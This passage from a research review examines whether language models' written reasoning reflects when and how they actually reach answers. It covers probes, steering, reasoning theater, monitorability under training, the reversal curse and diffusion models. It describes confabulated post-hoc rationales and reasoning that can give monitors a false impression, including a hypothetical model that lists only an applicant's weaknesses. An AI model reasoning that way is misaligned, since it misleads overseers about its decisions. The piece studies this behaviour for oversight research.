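The probe is a direction in the network's activations, and it scores a new question by how closely the question's activations point that way. Cox and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. It is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 on the ordering puzzles, the task where written reasoning tended to improve accuracy most.

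Cox and colleagues also repeated the older text tests on 50 correct responses per combination. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed without reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.000 | 6% | 78% |
| Ordering puzzles | 0.778 | 10% | 36% |
| Social judgements | 0.998 | 0% | 14% |
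| Sport | 0.961 | 10% | 42% |

The first row shows that a model's early leaning can still change. The probe predicted the answer perfectly, and the model rarely needed its reasoning to reach it. Yet when the researchers replaced that reasoning with a version that supported a different answer, the model usually followed the replacement.

A model, like a person, can reach an answer early and still explain it truthfully. It may recognise in one pass that an iPhone doesn't belong at Iwo Jima, and then write the real reason, that the battle took place decades before the phone existed. A high AUC on questions that a model finds easy is therefore evidence of when it reached its answer, but little evidence of whether its explanation is honest.

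### Changing the early answer

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues used steering, as Maar and colleagues had done with rhymes. At every token after the prompt, they added a multiple of w to push towards "yes" or subtracted it to push towards "no". They started from questions the model had answered correctly and increased the multiple until it reached 20 or the output became unreadable. As a control, they steered equally strongly in random directions at right angles to w.

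*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that steering along w flipped the answer in over half of cases. Steering along random directions also flipped answers, at a rate that levelled off at around 50 per cent, as one would expect if a strong enough push reduces a model to guessing between two options. For every model and task, w flipped more answers than random directions did, and the difference was largest in the 7- and 9-billion-parameter models.

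GPT-5-mini then sorted the reasoning that led to the steered, wrong answers. In some of it, the model invented a fact to support the new answer. For instance, it accepted a sentence about Lionel Messi taking a free throw because "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases the facts were right but the conclusion didn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. In a random sample of 200 responses, 47 were confabulations and 40 were of the second kind, but 108 contained a false statement and also drew a conclusion that didn't follow. More than half of the sample was thus simply bad reasoning, which strong steering can produce by damaging the model. (The judge accepted the other five as sound.)

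The confabulations most resemble what we would expect if a model chose its answer first and then argued for it, because the answer changed and the steps changed to match it. However, the researchers kept steering while the model wrote the answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly, without any early decision that persisted through the reasoning. To rule this out, they would have to stop steering before the answer, which they leave to future work.

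The result may also not extend to models trained to reason. In GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller OpenAI model, the probe did much worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models rely more on what they have written. Another possible explanation is that this steering method doesn't work on them.

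### A wrong answer that reasoning rarely corrects

Jo studied a case where the early answer is wrong, using the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car needs to be there, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recommended walking and justified it fluently. Jo put the question 210 times to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. It usually failed even when it could reason at length first, or when the prompt stated that the car was parked in the driveway. One response mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash, but did not follow up on this.

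Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to test whether "walk" was in the activations beforehand. Immediately before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 responses (68 per cent), compared with 17 per cent of the time on activations from unrelated texts. Six of the 22 responses ended by recommending driving, the correct answer, and the oracle answered "walk" in five of them. If the oracle is right, the activations in those five responses still favoured walking just before the model recommended driving.

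The evidence is thin, though, and only loosely supports the paper's title. At the start of the response, before any reasoning, the oracle answered "walk" in only 6 of the 16 cases where the model went on to recommend walking. The increase to 10 of 16 just before the recommendation could be chance. The oracle's accuracy also depended heavily on the question's wording. Shown activations from the recommendation itself, it got 11 of 16 right when asked whether the model would say walk or drive, but only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model would give.

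The behavioural result is better supported, at least for this one question and model. Someone reading the reasoning might miss the problem, because each argument for walking is sensible and the conclusion is wrong only because a premise is missing.

### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer throughout the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point they tried to predict the final choice in three ways: they applied a probe to the activations, made the model answer immediately, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and report which option, if any, it had settled on.

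On MMLU, where many questions only require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the monitor needed much more text. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it had to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave the model's eventual choice a probability above 90 per cent before the first word and throughout the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

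Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the difference between how fast the monitor's accuracy rises and how fast the probe's does. A difference of zero means that each stretch of text adds as much to the monitor's accuracy as to the probe's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks were closer for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 also had less of the answer available at the start of an MMLU question. Lanham and colleagues had found the same pattern with truncation, and here it appears in the activations of models trained to reason.

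The researchers' measurements support the claim that the written reasoning on easy questions doesn't reveal how confident the model already is. They don't establish that the reasoning is done for show, as the researchers' term "performative" suggests. Going through the other options may be a real check that happens not to change the answer. In another example, DeepSeek-R1 reached 90 per cent confidence in an answer about Python, then changed it after its reasoning took into account that the question concerned a newer version of the language. Reasoning that comes after high confidence can therefore still affect the answer.

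Changes of course in the text also seem to be related to the probe's confidence. Steps in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation were about half as common in responses where that confidence stayed above 90 per cent throughout. But these steps didn't consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's output, so the researchers can't say whether the writing caused the change or reflected it.

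When DeepSeek-R1 stopped as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent, it wrote 68 per cent fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97 per cent of its accuracy. The reduction in tokens is a practical measure of how much of the reasoning on those questions wasn't needed for the answer.

### Training away the surplus

Scalena and colleagues, in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), locate a sharp boundary in reasoning after which, by Jo's account, further steps no longer affect the answer. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, trained models not to write such steps. They cut a response of T steps after each step and told the model to answer. If step c is the first after which it answers correctly, everything later counts as theatre, and the share of theatre is

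$$\frac{T-c}{T-1}$$

A ten-step response that could have ended after the fourth step scores 6/9, or 0.67. Running this test throughout training would be slow, so the researchers trained a probe to recognise surplus steps from the original model's activations, then froze both the probe and that model. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained wrote eight responses to each problem. Each correct response earned a reward unless the probe's average score for it was too high.

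Theatre fell by 11 to 100 per cent across four tasks, but the 100 per cent was a fall from three responses in 500 to none, on school mathematics. On exam questions the number fell from eight in 500 to four. The effect is clear only on the programming task, where the number fell from 35 of 131 responses to 10. On that task, a GPT-4.1 judge that didn't see the probe's scores rated 73 per cent of responses as faithful, up from 49 per cent. Penalising length alone made the responses shorter but increased the number with theatre to 49 of 131. The filter's effect on accuracy is uncertain. The model trained with the filter reached a higher peak during training, but at the end it solved 24 of the programming problems, compared with 28 for the model trained without it.

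Parekh and Goyal call the property they changed temporal faithfulness, meaning that the model stops writing once its answer is available. They distinguish it from whether the steps imply the answer and whether they caused it. Removing the surplus text written after the answer is available doesn't make the remaining text more accurate. The measure starts at the first correct answer, so a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question can make it start too early. A response that never reaches the correct answer scores zero, so the measure would find no theatre in the arguments for walking to the car wash.

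### What the training data changes

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied when some models become easier to monitor without any training aimed at it. They trained two small models by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and the right format, using mathematics, code, science, instructions with strict requirements, or mixtures of these. They then gave the models hints and had a monitor judge from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears, so catching 80 per cent and clearing 90 per cent gives 0.72.

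How much training improved monitorability depended on the data. Training on instructions, alone or mixed with other data, gave the most consistent gains. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 of 800 steps. Training on science made Qwen3-4B slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder to monitor on code. In the smaller model, training on very hard mathematics problems led to an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. Models that got better at the tasks didn't reliably become easier to monitor.

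Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In these models, monitorability rose as the reasoning and the answer drew more on the prompt, and it tended to fall as the answer drew more on the reasoning. Since the hints are in the prompt, a model that attends more to the prompt may mention them more often without relying any more on its written steps. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability. They also swapped the conclusion at the end of the reasoning to see whether the answer would change to match. In Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that were easier to monitor usually did better on this test, but the link was less consistent in the other model.

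Both models were also harder to monitor on harder test questions. This result isn't directly comparable with the seemingly opposite one in *Reasoning Theater*, which measured when an answer becomes available, whereas Xiong and colleagues measured whether a monitor can detect a hint. A model that can't answer a hard question even with written steps may rely on the hint, and its training doesn't require it to write that down.

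## Reversal tests: reasoning from the end to the beginning

Writing a post-hoc rationale means working backwards from an answer to steps that could have led to it. Left-to-right models are very bad at one simple backward task, recalling a fact in the opposite order from the one they learned. Diffusion models are better at it, which suggests they may also be better at rationalising.

### A fact learned in one direction

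Suppose a model learns the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". It can then say who Daphne Barrington is, but if someone asks who directed *A Journey Through Time*, it does no better than guess. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave this failure its name. They made up facts about celebrities so that no model could have met them before. Thirty facts put the name first and thirty put the description first, each in 30 different wordings. They trained GPT-3 further on these sentences and then asked about every fact in both directions. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave these shares of correct answers:

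| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent figure is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name. In the reversed questions, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the list. Larger models, more data and extra facts that appeared in both orders did not help.

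Berglund and colleagues also tested models on facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79 per cent of the time. When they took the 1,573 pairs it knew and asked it to name the parent's child, it succeeded for only 33 per cent, even with ten attempts at each question. This result is harder to interpret because they had selected the pairs GPT-4 knew in one direction, which exaggerates the gap, and because OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal information about individuals. But Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

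The curse almost disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Given a sentence like the one about Daphne Barrington and three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed such facts at least 96 per cent of the time, including one with only 350 million parameters. Some older models can't do this. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tested GPT-2 on sentences about a father and son, and in the reversed version the model strongly favoured the wrong name of the two in the prompt.

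### Newer models

The clean version of the test still defeats recent left-to-right models. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, trained five models on facts in one direction only. The table gives the accuracy for four of them, first in the trained direction and then in reverse:

| Facts | LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | Dream 7B (diffusion) | Qwen-2.5 7B | Qwen-3.5 4B |
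|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 76.7 / 48.3 | 62.0 / 50.0 | 89.9 / 0.5 | 99.0 / 3.0 |
| Child, then parent | 87.7 / 43.7 | 83.0 / 54.0 | 89.0 / 1.4 | 100.0 / 1.0 |
| Mixed facts (T-REx) | 92.3 / 81.5 | 83.0 / 35.0 | 89.8 / 2.3 | 100.0 / 0.0 |

Jeon and colleagues included Qwen-3.5 to see whether a model built for reasoning would avoid the reversal curse. However, they limited every answer to 32 tokens, so the model had almost no room to reason.

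Reasoning does seem to help. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the leading models at the time, could supply 95 to 98 per cent of the facts when the prompt contained the text that led up to them. Without reasoning first, they still couldn't reliably answer questions about 25 to 33 per cent of the facts. The models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, except when they could pick from several options. So they had stored the connection and could recognise the right name, but often couldn't produce it. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. Since the web may well contain many of these facts in both orders, the study shows how often the problem affects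 users, but is weaker evidence of what a model does with a fact it has seen in only one order.

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) shows how reasoning can get around the reversal curse. Its model learned to write out a search before answering, recalling descriptions in the direction it had learned until one matched the question. On Berglund and colleagues' facts, this worked better than ordinary training but not as well as putting the fact in the prompt. The written steps are probably necessary, because they turn a backward question the model can't answer into forward questions it can.

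### Why the order matters

*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to what the model has to predict during training. If A is the name and B is the description, the probability of the pair factors in either order, as it does for reasoning and answers. But when the name comes first in the text, left-to-right training rewards the model only for getting p(A) and p(B | A) right. The reversed question needs p(A | B), which the model is never trained to predict from this text. In principle, the model could compute it with Bayes' rule, but that takes a sum over every name it has learned, and its training doesn't reward this calculation. The model that writes out a search does a small part of the calculation in its text.

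If this explanation is right, a model that learns to predict any part of a text from any other part should not have the problem. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with made-up pairs of token sequences. A left-to-right model recalled 100 per cent of them forwards and none backwards. A model that learned by filling in a fixed share of masked tokens did badly in both directions, at 21 and 22 per cent. A fixed share is a handicap because a long name is rarely masked completely, so the model can complete it from the part still visible. When the share varied at random between none and all of the tokens, which is essentially how LLaDA learns, the model scored 100 per cent in both directions.

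The advantage was smaller on realistic text. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the model with random masking answered 7.9 per cent of the reversed questions correctly, compared with 4.3 per cent for a left-to-right model of the same size. The left-to-right model did better on forward questions, with 14 per cent against 11.

Masking alone doesn't fully explain the success. In training, a diffusion model sees "▢ is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" and learns to fill the gap from words on its right. In the reversed question, "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is ▢", the same words are on the left, and it isn't obvious that the first skill should carry over to the second. Jeon and colleagues studied this in a network with a single layer. There, a visible token B at position j adds the following amount to the score of A at position i:

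$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

Y is how strongly B supports A as the missing token, regardless of B's position, and α is the amount of attention from the gap to B's position. Training on the forward sentence increases Y, and the reversed question uses the same Y with a different α. Forward training helps with the reversed question only if the network keeps positional information out of Y. In short sequences, a network that mixed positional information into Y answered 11.5 per cent of reversed questions correctly, while two designs that kept it out answered 43.1 and 99.8 per cent. All three answered at least 98 per cent correctly in the forward direction.

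Even a model that answers in both directions may not store the fact as a single representation. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared the activations for a fact and its reverse in models that had overcome the reversal curse, and found them far apart, as if the models had stored the two directions separately. When the researchers never masked the name during training, so that the models never had to predict it, accuracy in the reversed direction fell to zero. This fits Jeon and colleagues' account, in which a model learns "A from B" and "B from A" separately and can then use each in a new position. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked only for simple geometric relations, though, so a more complicated link may exist.

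Kitouni and colleagues also tried a puzzle that is closer to reasoning. Several paths lead out from one point, and the model has to write down the path that ends at a given goal. The left-to-right model got 50 per cent right, no better than choosing a path at random, and the model with random masking got 100 per cent. Only the first step is difficult. Training always shows the left-to-right model the correct path so far, so after the first step it can read each next point off the list of connections and gets little practice at looking ahead to the goal.

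### Remedies for left-to-right models

The simplest remedy is to train on the text backwards as well as forwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, compared several ways of reversing a sentence. Take "Anna Weber is the director of Night Train":

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reverse every word | Train Night of director the is Weber Anna |
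| Keep names intact | Night Train of director the is Anna Weber |
| Reverse random chunks | Night Train / the director of / Anna Weber is |

Reversing the order of all the words teaches the model to produce "Weber Anna", which is of little use when it has to write "Anna Weber". In a test with artificial five-word names, this method scored only 2 per cent, while reversing the text but keeping names intact scored 100 per cent. Reversing the order of random chunks worked as well, provided the chunks could be as long as the names.

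Training on text reversed in random chunks helped a model with 7 billion parameters recall invented facts like those used by Berglund and colleagues. Its accuracy rose from 0 to 99 per cent when recalling a name from a description, and from 4 to 70 per cent when recalling a description from a name. Real facts improved much less. A smaller model that had learned from reversed text throughout its main training named a celebrity from the parent in 3.6 per cent of cases, up from 0.9 per cent. On standard benchmarks, it scored slightly below an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computing power, but matched or beat one trained on the same texts.

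Later work suggests that left-to-right models can learn to reverse facts without backward text. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) adds a form of regularisation to the training data and shows that this works even for a one-layer model. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) finds that the models it tested had learned inverse relations, such as parent and child, and that reversal failures nearly disappear if training shows both orders. Left-to-right writing therefore causes the curse only when the training data gives a fact in just one order.

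### Poems and family trees

To test LLaDA, Nie and colleagues used 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. They gave each model one line and asked for the next or the previous one, with no special training for the task:

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA's two scores are close together mainly because it does much worse than the other two models on the forward task. It beats both on the reverse task, despite having trained on far less text than Qwen2.5. But recalling a line of verse involves no inference, so the result is about memory more than reasoning.

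Diffusion models can also fail at reversal, as He, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *DiffER*. They taught LLaDA statements of the form "A's parent is B" and then how to answer one kind of question about them. It correctly answered 92 per cent of questions like "Who is A's parent?", but only 46.7 per cent of "Who is B's child?" and 24.9 per cent of "Whose parent is B?". Much of the drop may come from unfamiliar phrasing rather than the reversal curse, because the model also got only 24.5 per cent on "Whose child is A?", which runs in the trained direction and differs only in wording. Another cause is that LLaDA fills in tokens separately, so it sometimes gets part of a name right and invents the rest. The proposed remedy masks whole names at once and adds reversed examples, but it raised the two reversed scores by only 3.1 and 1.4 percentage points.

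### Models that read or reason backwards

Researchers have also trained models to predict text entirely from right to left. Papadopoulos and colleagues found a small difference between the two directions in every language and model size they tried. But a model can be worse at predicting backward text and still learn as much from it. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), GPT-2 models trained on reversed neuroscience papers predicted the text less well than forward versions, but did about as well on BrainBench, which tests how well models predict the results of neuroscience studies.

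The largest of these experiments is a model with 7 billion parameters that Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *LEDOM*. It learned from 435 billion tokens, all from right to left. It doesn't suffer from the reversal curse in the usual direction, and it can infer likely causes from outcomes and write questions to fit given answers. Yin and colleagues used it to check other models' mathematics. A forward model proposes several solutions y to a problem x, and they rank these by combining two probabilities:

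$$p(y\mid x)\quad\text{and}\quad p(x\mid y)$$

The second is the backward model's estimate of how likely the problem is, given the solution. If a solution has drifted away from the problem, the backward model should assign the problem a low probability. The ranking improved results by up to 6.6 per cent on one mathematics competition and 15 per cent on another. It would be a weak test of honesty, since an argument for a wrong answer can still repeat every detail of the question.

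Ordinary left-to-right models can learn to reason backwards too. In *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a larger model writes a solution to each problem, then a backward version of the problem and a solution to that. If the original problem is to find the total number of seats on 12 buses with 40 seats each, the backward version might be to find how many 40-seat buses have 480 seats in total. A smaller model then trains on all of this. The idea comes from how people check their work by doing it in reverse. *Reason from Future* (2025) makes a model alternate between the two directions while it solves a problem, as people often do with mazes. The model first works out what the last stage before the goal would have to be, makes that the new goal, and then takes a step forward from the start.

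### Does the ability to reverse lead to rationalising?

One could argue that a diffusion model's written reasoning is more likely than a left-to-right model's to be a post-hoc rationale, because writing such a rationale requires inferring steps from an answer, and diffusion models are better at inferring earlier text from later text.

Reversal tests are weak evidence for this argument because they measure recall from memory, and a model that rationalises doesn't have to recall its answer. The answer is already on a diffusion model's canvas, and it may be in a left-to-right model's prompt, for instance as the opinion of a supposed professor. Even the smallest GPT-3 could reverse facts in its prompt, and left-to-right models readily write post-hoc rationales for answers that a prompt suggests, despite the reversal curse. Diffusion models would have an advantage only when a rationale needs a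 fact that the model learned in the reverse order.

Working backwards is also often a perfectly good way to reason. Suppose someone wants to prove that for any two positive numbers

$$\frac{a}{b}+\frac{b}{a}\ge 2$$

They might start from the claim and multiply both sides by ab, which gives a² + b² ≥ 2ab, or (a − b)² ≥ 0. A square is never negative, so the claim is true. They would then write the proof in the opposite order, starting from the square. The finished proof doesn't show how they found it, but every step is valid and a reader can check it.

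This differs from a rationale in what happens when the search fails. If the claim had been that the sum is at least 3, the same steps would have led to a² + b² ≥ 3ab, which is false when both numbers are 1. An honest mathematician would then drop the claim, but someone who had to defend it would slip in a false step. Researchers could test models the same way, by giving them wrong answers to work back from and counting how often the models report that no valid route exists.

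Checking each step is enough to verify a proof, but not to assess a judgement. A model that has settled on rejecting a job applicant can list five true weaknesses and leave out ten strengths. Each statement would pass a check, but the reader would still get the wrong impression of how the model weighed the case. If early answers in diffusion models endanger oversight, the danger is greatest in tasks like this, to which reversal tests don't apply.

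Finally, a test of what a model can do doesn't show what it did in a particular output. People who can recite the alphabet backwards still usually recite it forwards. Reversal scores don't show how the ability works either. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that two training methods both overcame the reversal curse but organised the facts differently inside the network. To find out whether a model reasoned from its answer in a given case, researchers need to know when the answer settled and whether the reasoning steps could still have changed it.

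## Records of when diffusion models settle their answers

Several teams have saved a diffusion model's best guess for every position after every denoising step to see when it settles its answer. In some studies the answer appears almost at once, and in others it appears near the end. Much of this difference comes from the tasks and from the order in which the program let the model fill in positions.

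### How early the right answer appears

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, had LLaDA solve problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, on a canvas of 256 tokens. They noted the first step at which the model's best guesses matched the correct answer, and counted only problems that it also got right in the end. The table shows how many of these answers had appeared after a quarter and after half of the steps:

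| Which tokens the program kept first | By 25% of steps | By 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident, in blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" placed near the end beforehand | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random, on the whole canvas | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 97 per cent, but with LLaDA's usual rule the figure is 24 per cent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the program worked in blocks for one and on the whole canvas for the other. LLaDA also solves fewer problems when the program keeps tokens at random (63.8 against 71.3 per cent on a canvas of 128 tokens), and those it still solves are probably easier.

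The second row is the most informative because the cue "Answer:" triples the share of correct answers that appear by the halfway point, even though it contains no information about the number. Without the cue, the model also has to settle the length of its explanation, which determines where the answer goes. A log of the tokens at the answer's position can't show whether the model hasn't yet computed the number or has computed it but hasn't settled where it goes. Some of the apparent delay in reasoning is therefore a delay in settling the layout.

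In one example, the question is how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs two of blue and half as much white. Halfway through generation, the output already contained "The answer is 3", but the positions for "2 / 2 = 1" were still blank. A model can easily do this sum in a single forward pass, so theory allows it to answer before writing out the steps.

A first match is weaker evidence than stabilisation, because the model may change its guess again. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that LLaDA had the right answer to 80.5 per cent of GSM8K problems at some step, but to only 68.5 per cent at the end. On one problem it guessed 25, the correct answer, at step 55 of 64, but 2 at the last step. Some of the right answers that it later dropped must have been luck, since the model guesses again at every step. On Countdown, a harder task in which the model combines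 given numbers to reach a target, right answers appeared later.

Li and colleagues used early answers to save time. Their program, Prophet, compares the scores of the two most likely tokens at each answer position. Once the average gap is large enough, it ends the run early by filling all the remaining blanks in one pass. On GSM8K, the required gap falls from 8 to 3.5 during a run. A gap of 8 means the first token is about 3,000 times as probable as the second (e⁸), and a gap of 3.5 means it is about 33 times as probable.

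LLaDA then needed 160 steps on average instead of 256 and solved 77.9 per cent of the problems, up from 77.1 per cent. At one token per step, about 96 positions were still blank when the program stopped. Some would have held only padding, but the model did not need whatever reasoning belonged there to reach its answer. On other tasks, stopping early sometimes reduced accuracy. LLaDA lost 3.3 points on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and Dream, another open diffusion model, lost 1.5 points on MMLU. The savings were smallest on programming tasks.

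A fixed limit on steps lowered accuracy far more than Prophet's flexible one. On the same canvas, LLaDA solved 76.2 per cent of the GSM8K problems with 128 steps, 58.8 per cent with 64 and 7.7 per cent with 16. Many problems evidently need the later steps, and Prophet works because it keeps running steps when the model's confidence is low. When LLaDA's final answer was wrong, the answer had usually last changed in the final fifth of the run. So on these problems, at least, the model didn't usually settle on a wrong answer early and then produce reasoning to support it.

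### Asking for the answer first

Yu and colleagues tested prompts that require the answer to appear above the reasoning. A left-to-right model then has to answer before it has written any steps, but a diffusion model can fill in the answer last.

Yu and colleagues compared LLaDA with Dream, a left-to-right model that its developers retrained for diffusion, and with Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model. On GSM8K, putting the answer first reduced accuracy by 67 per cent for Qwen, 46 per cent for Dream and between 2 and 4 per cent for LLaDA. The paper isn't consistent about whether these are percentage points or relative drops, but the ranking is the same either way. Yu and colleagues call LLaDA's stability "order robustness".

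LLaDA gains from written reasoning, which matters because a model that didn't would look just as robust. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found that LLaDA solved 45.7 per cent of a sample of GSM8K problems when told to give only the answer, and 77.7 per cent when it could also reason.

To see how LLaDA copes, Yu and colleagues used their arithmetic problems with numbers hidden in filler, a set of 1,000 called ReasonOrderQA. The numbers appear in sentences like "The secret key X is 42", and the formulas come in four levels of difficulty. The model has to write the answer, then its reasoning, then the numbers it found. The log counts the answer as present once all its tokens are on the canvas:

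| Formula | Answer present, left-to-right order | Answer present, most confident first | Draft lists the hidden numbers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | step 10.0 | step 10.1 | step 87 | about 99% |
| X + Y − Z | step 10.1 | step 12.8 | step 49 | about 55% |
| (X + Y) × Z | step 11.9 | step 63.1 | step 63 | about 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | step 13.4 | step 203.1 | step 20 | about 1% |

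The last two columns are for the confidence rule, under which confident tokens go first. In the left-to-right condition, LLaDA still guessed the whole canvas but had to keep its guesses in reading order. The answer arrived within 14 steps at every level, so the long delays in the next column come from the confidence rule. LLaDA's average confidence in its answer tokens was about 0.99 for simple addition and 0.55 for the nested formula.

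On simple addition, LLaDA clearly reached a correct answer without written reasoning. It keeps one token per step, so at step 10 its draft held about ten tokens, including the answer. The model must have found the three numbers and added them inside the network. The draft didn't reliably list the numbers until step 87, although part of that delay may again be due to layout, because the test checks for them only under the heading "Retrieval:".

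The results for the harder levels are less clear. On (X + Y) × Z, correct answers appeared at about step 30 on average, well before the overall average of 63, so the answers that appeared latest were mostly wrong. This complicates Yu and colleagues' argument that the delay gives the model time to work out the answer. Besides using different formulas, the levels differ in the size of their hidden numbers, which go up to 20 at the first level and 100 at the last two. Multiplication also produces longer answers, which may take more tokens to complete.

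The delay accounts for only about 10 of the 28 percentage points by which LLaDA outperformed Qwen when the answer had to come first. Under that condition, LLaDA solved 57.3 per cent of all the problems with the confidence rule and 47.2 per cent in strict left-to-right order. Qwen solved 29.4 per cent, down from 91.8 per cent with reasoning first. The rest of the gap must come from some other difference between the models, perhaps that LLaDA is better at finding and adding a few numbers without writing out the steps.

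Yu and colleagues also found that order robustness fails under some conditions. On X + Y − Z, producing the answer appears about as easy for the model as finding the numbers, so the confidence rule doesn't delay the answer. LLaDA settles on an answer at about step 13, gets it wrong nearly half the time and can't correct it afterwards. A long canvas makes this worse. When the canvas had 64 positions instead of 256, the draft listed the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 steps at every level, and accuracy kept improving after that.

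On Math500, a set of competition problems, the answer was present at about step 49 for the two easiest levels and between steps 68 and 73 for the other three. Answers appeared later on harder problems, as on ReasonOrderQA, but the trend was much weaker, so ReasonOrderQA's jump from step 10 to step 203 isn't typical of ordinary mathematics.

### Stabilisation and commitment on image questions

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, measured stabilisation and commitment separately in LaViDa, a diffusion model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. It worked on a canvas of 128 tokens for 64 steps, in a single block. They tracked the answer letter that LaViDa finally chose, whether or not it was correct. They also recorded how much of the canvas before the answer was still blank at that moment. The averages, with steps counted from zero, were:

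| Questions | Answer stabilises | Answer commits | Reasoning area still blank at stabilisation | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V*Bench (finding details in photographs) | step 6.4 | step 23.7 | 89.4% | 41.9% |
| M³CoT (several steps of reasoning) | step 0.9 | step 7.6 | 98.1% | 71.5% |
| ScienceQA (school science) | step 1.9 | step 12.1 | 96.2% | 62.5% |

On M³CoT, a test meant to require several steps of reasoning, LaViDa's final answer letter was typically its best guess by the second generation step. The blank space in the reasoning area adds little to this finding, because the program commits two tokens per step and can have placed only about four of the 128 by then. Kim and Choi note that the percentage left blank is not independent evidence that the answer settled early. They also stopped the model from ending its text early, so part of the "reasoning area" may have been filler.

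LaViDa's wrong answers settled about as early as its right ones, unlike the wrong answers on GSM8K. On M³CoT, 97.1 per cent of the reasoning area was blank when a wrong answer settled, compared with 98.5 per cent for a right one. With only a few letters to choose from, a model can favour one on weak grounds from the start and keep it because nothing later counts against it. An answer that settles early on such questions is therefore not evidence that the model worked it out.

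Kim and Choi then repeated the V*Bench test with blocks of 8 tokens. On average, the answer now stabilised at step 53.8 and committed at step 56.0, and the share of the reasoning area left blank fell from 89.4 to 1.7 per cent. The shorter blocks also changed what the log could record, so these results do not establish that the model now reasoned first.

With 16 blocks and 64 steps, each block gets four steps. The log contains guesses only for the block in progress, so an answer in the fourteenth block doesn't appear until step 52. The log therefore can't show whether LaViDa would have picked the same letter at step 6. The average gap of 2.2 steps between stabilisation and commitment is close to the three-step maximum possible within a block, so the answer was often stable almost as soon as the log could record it.

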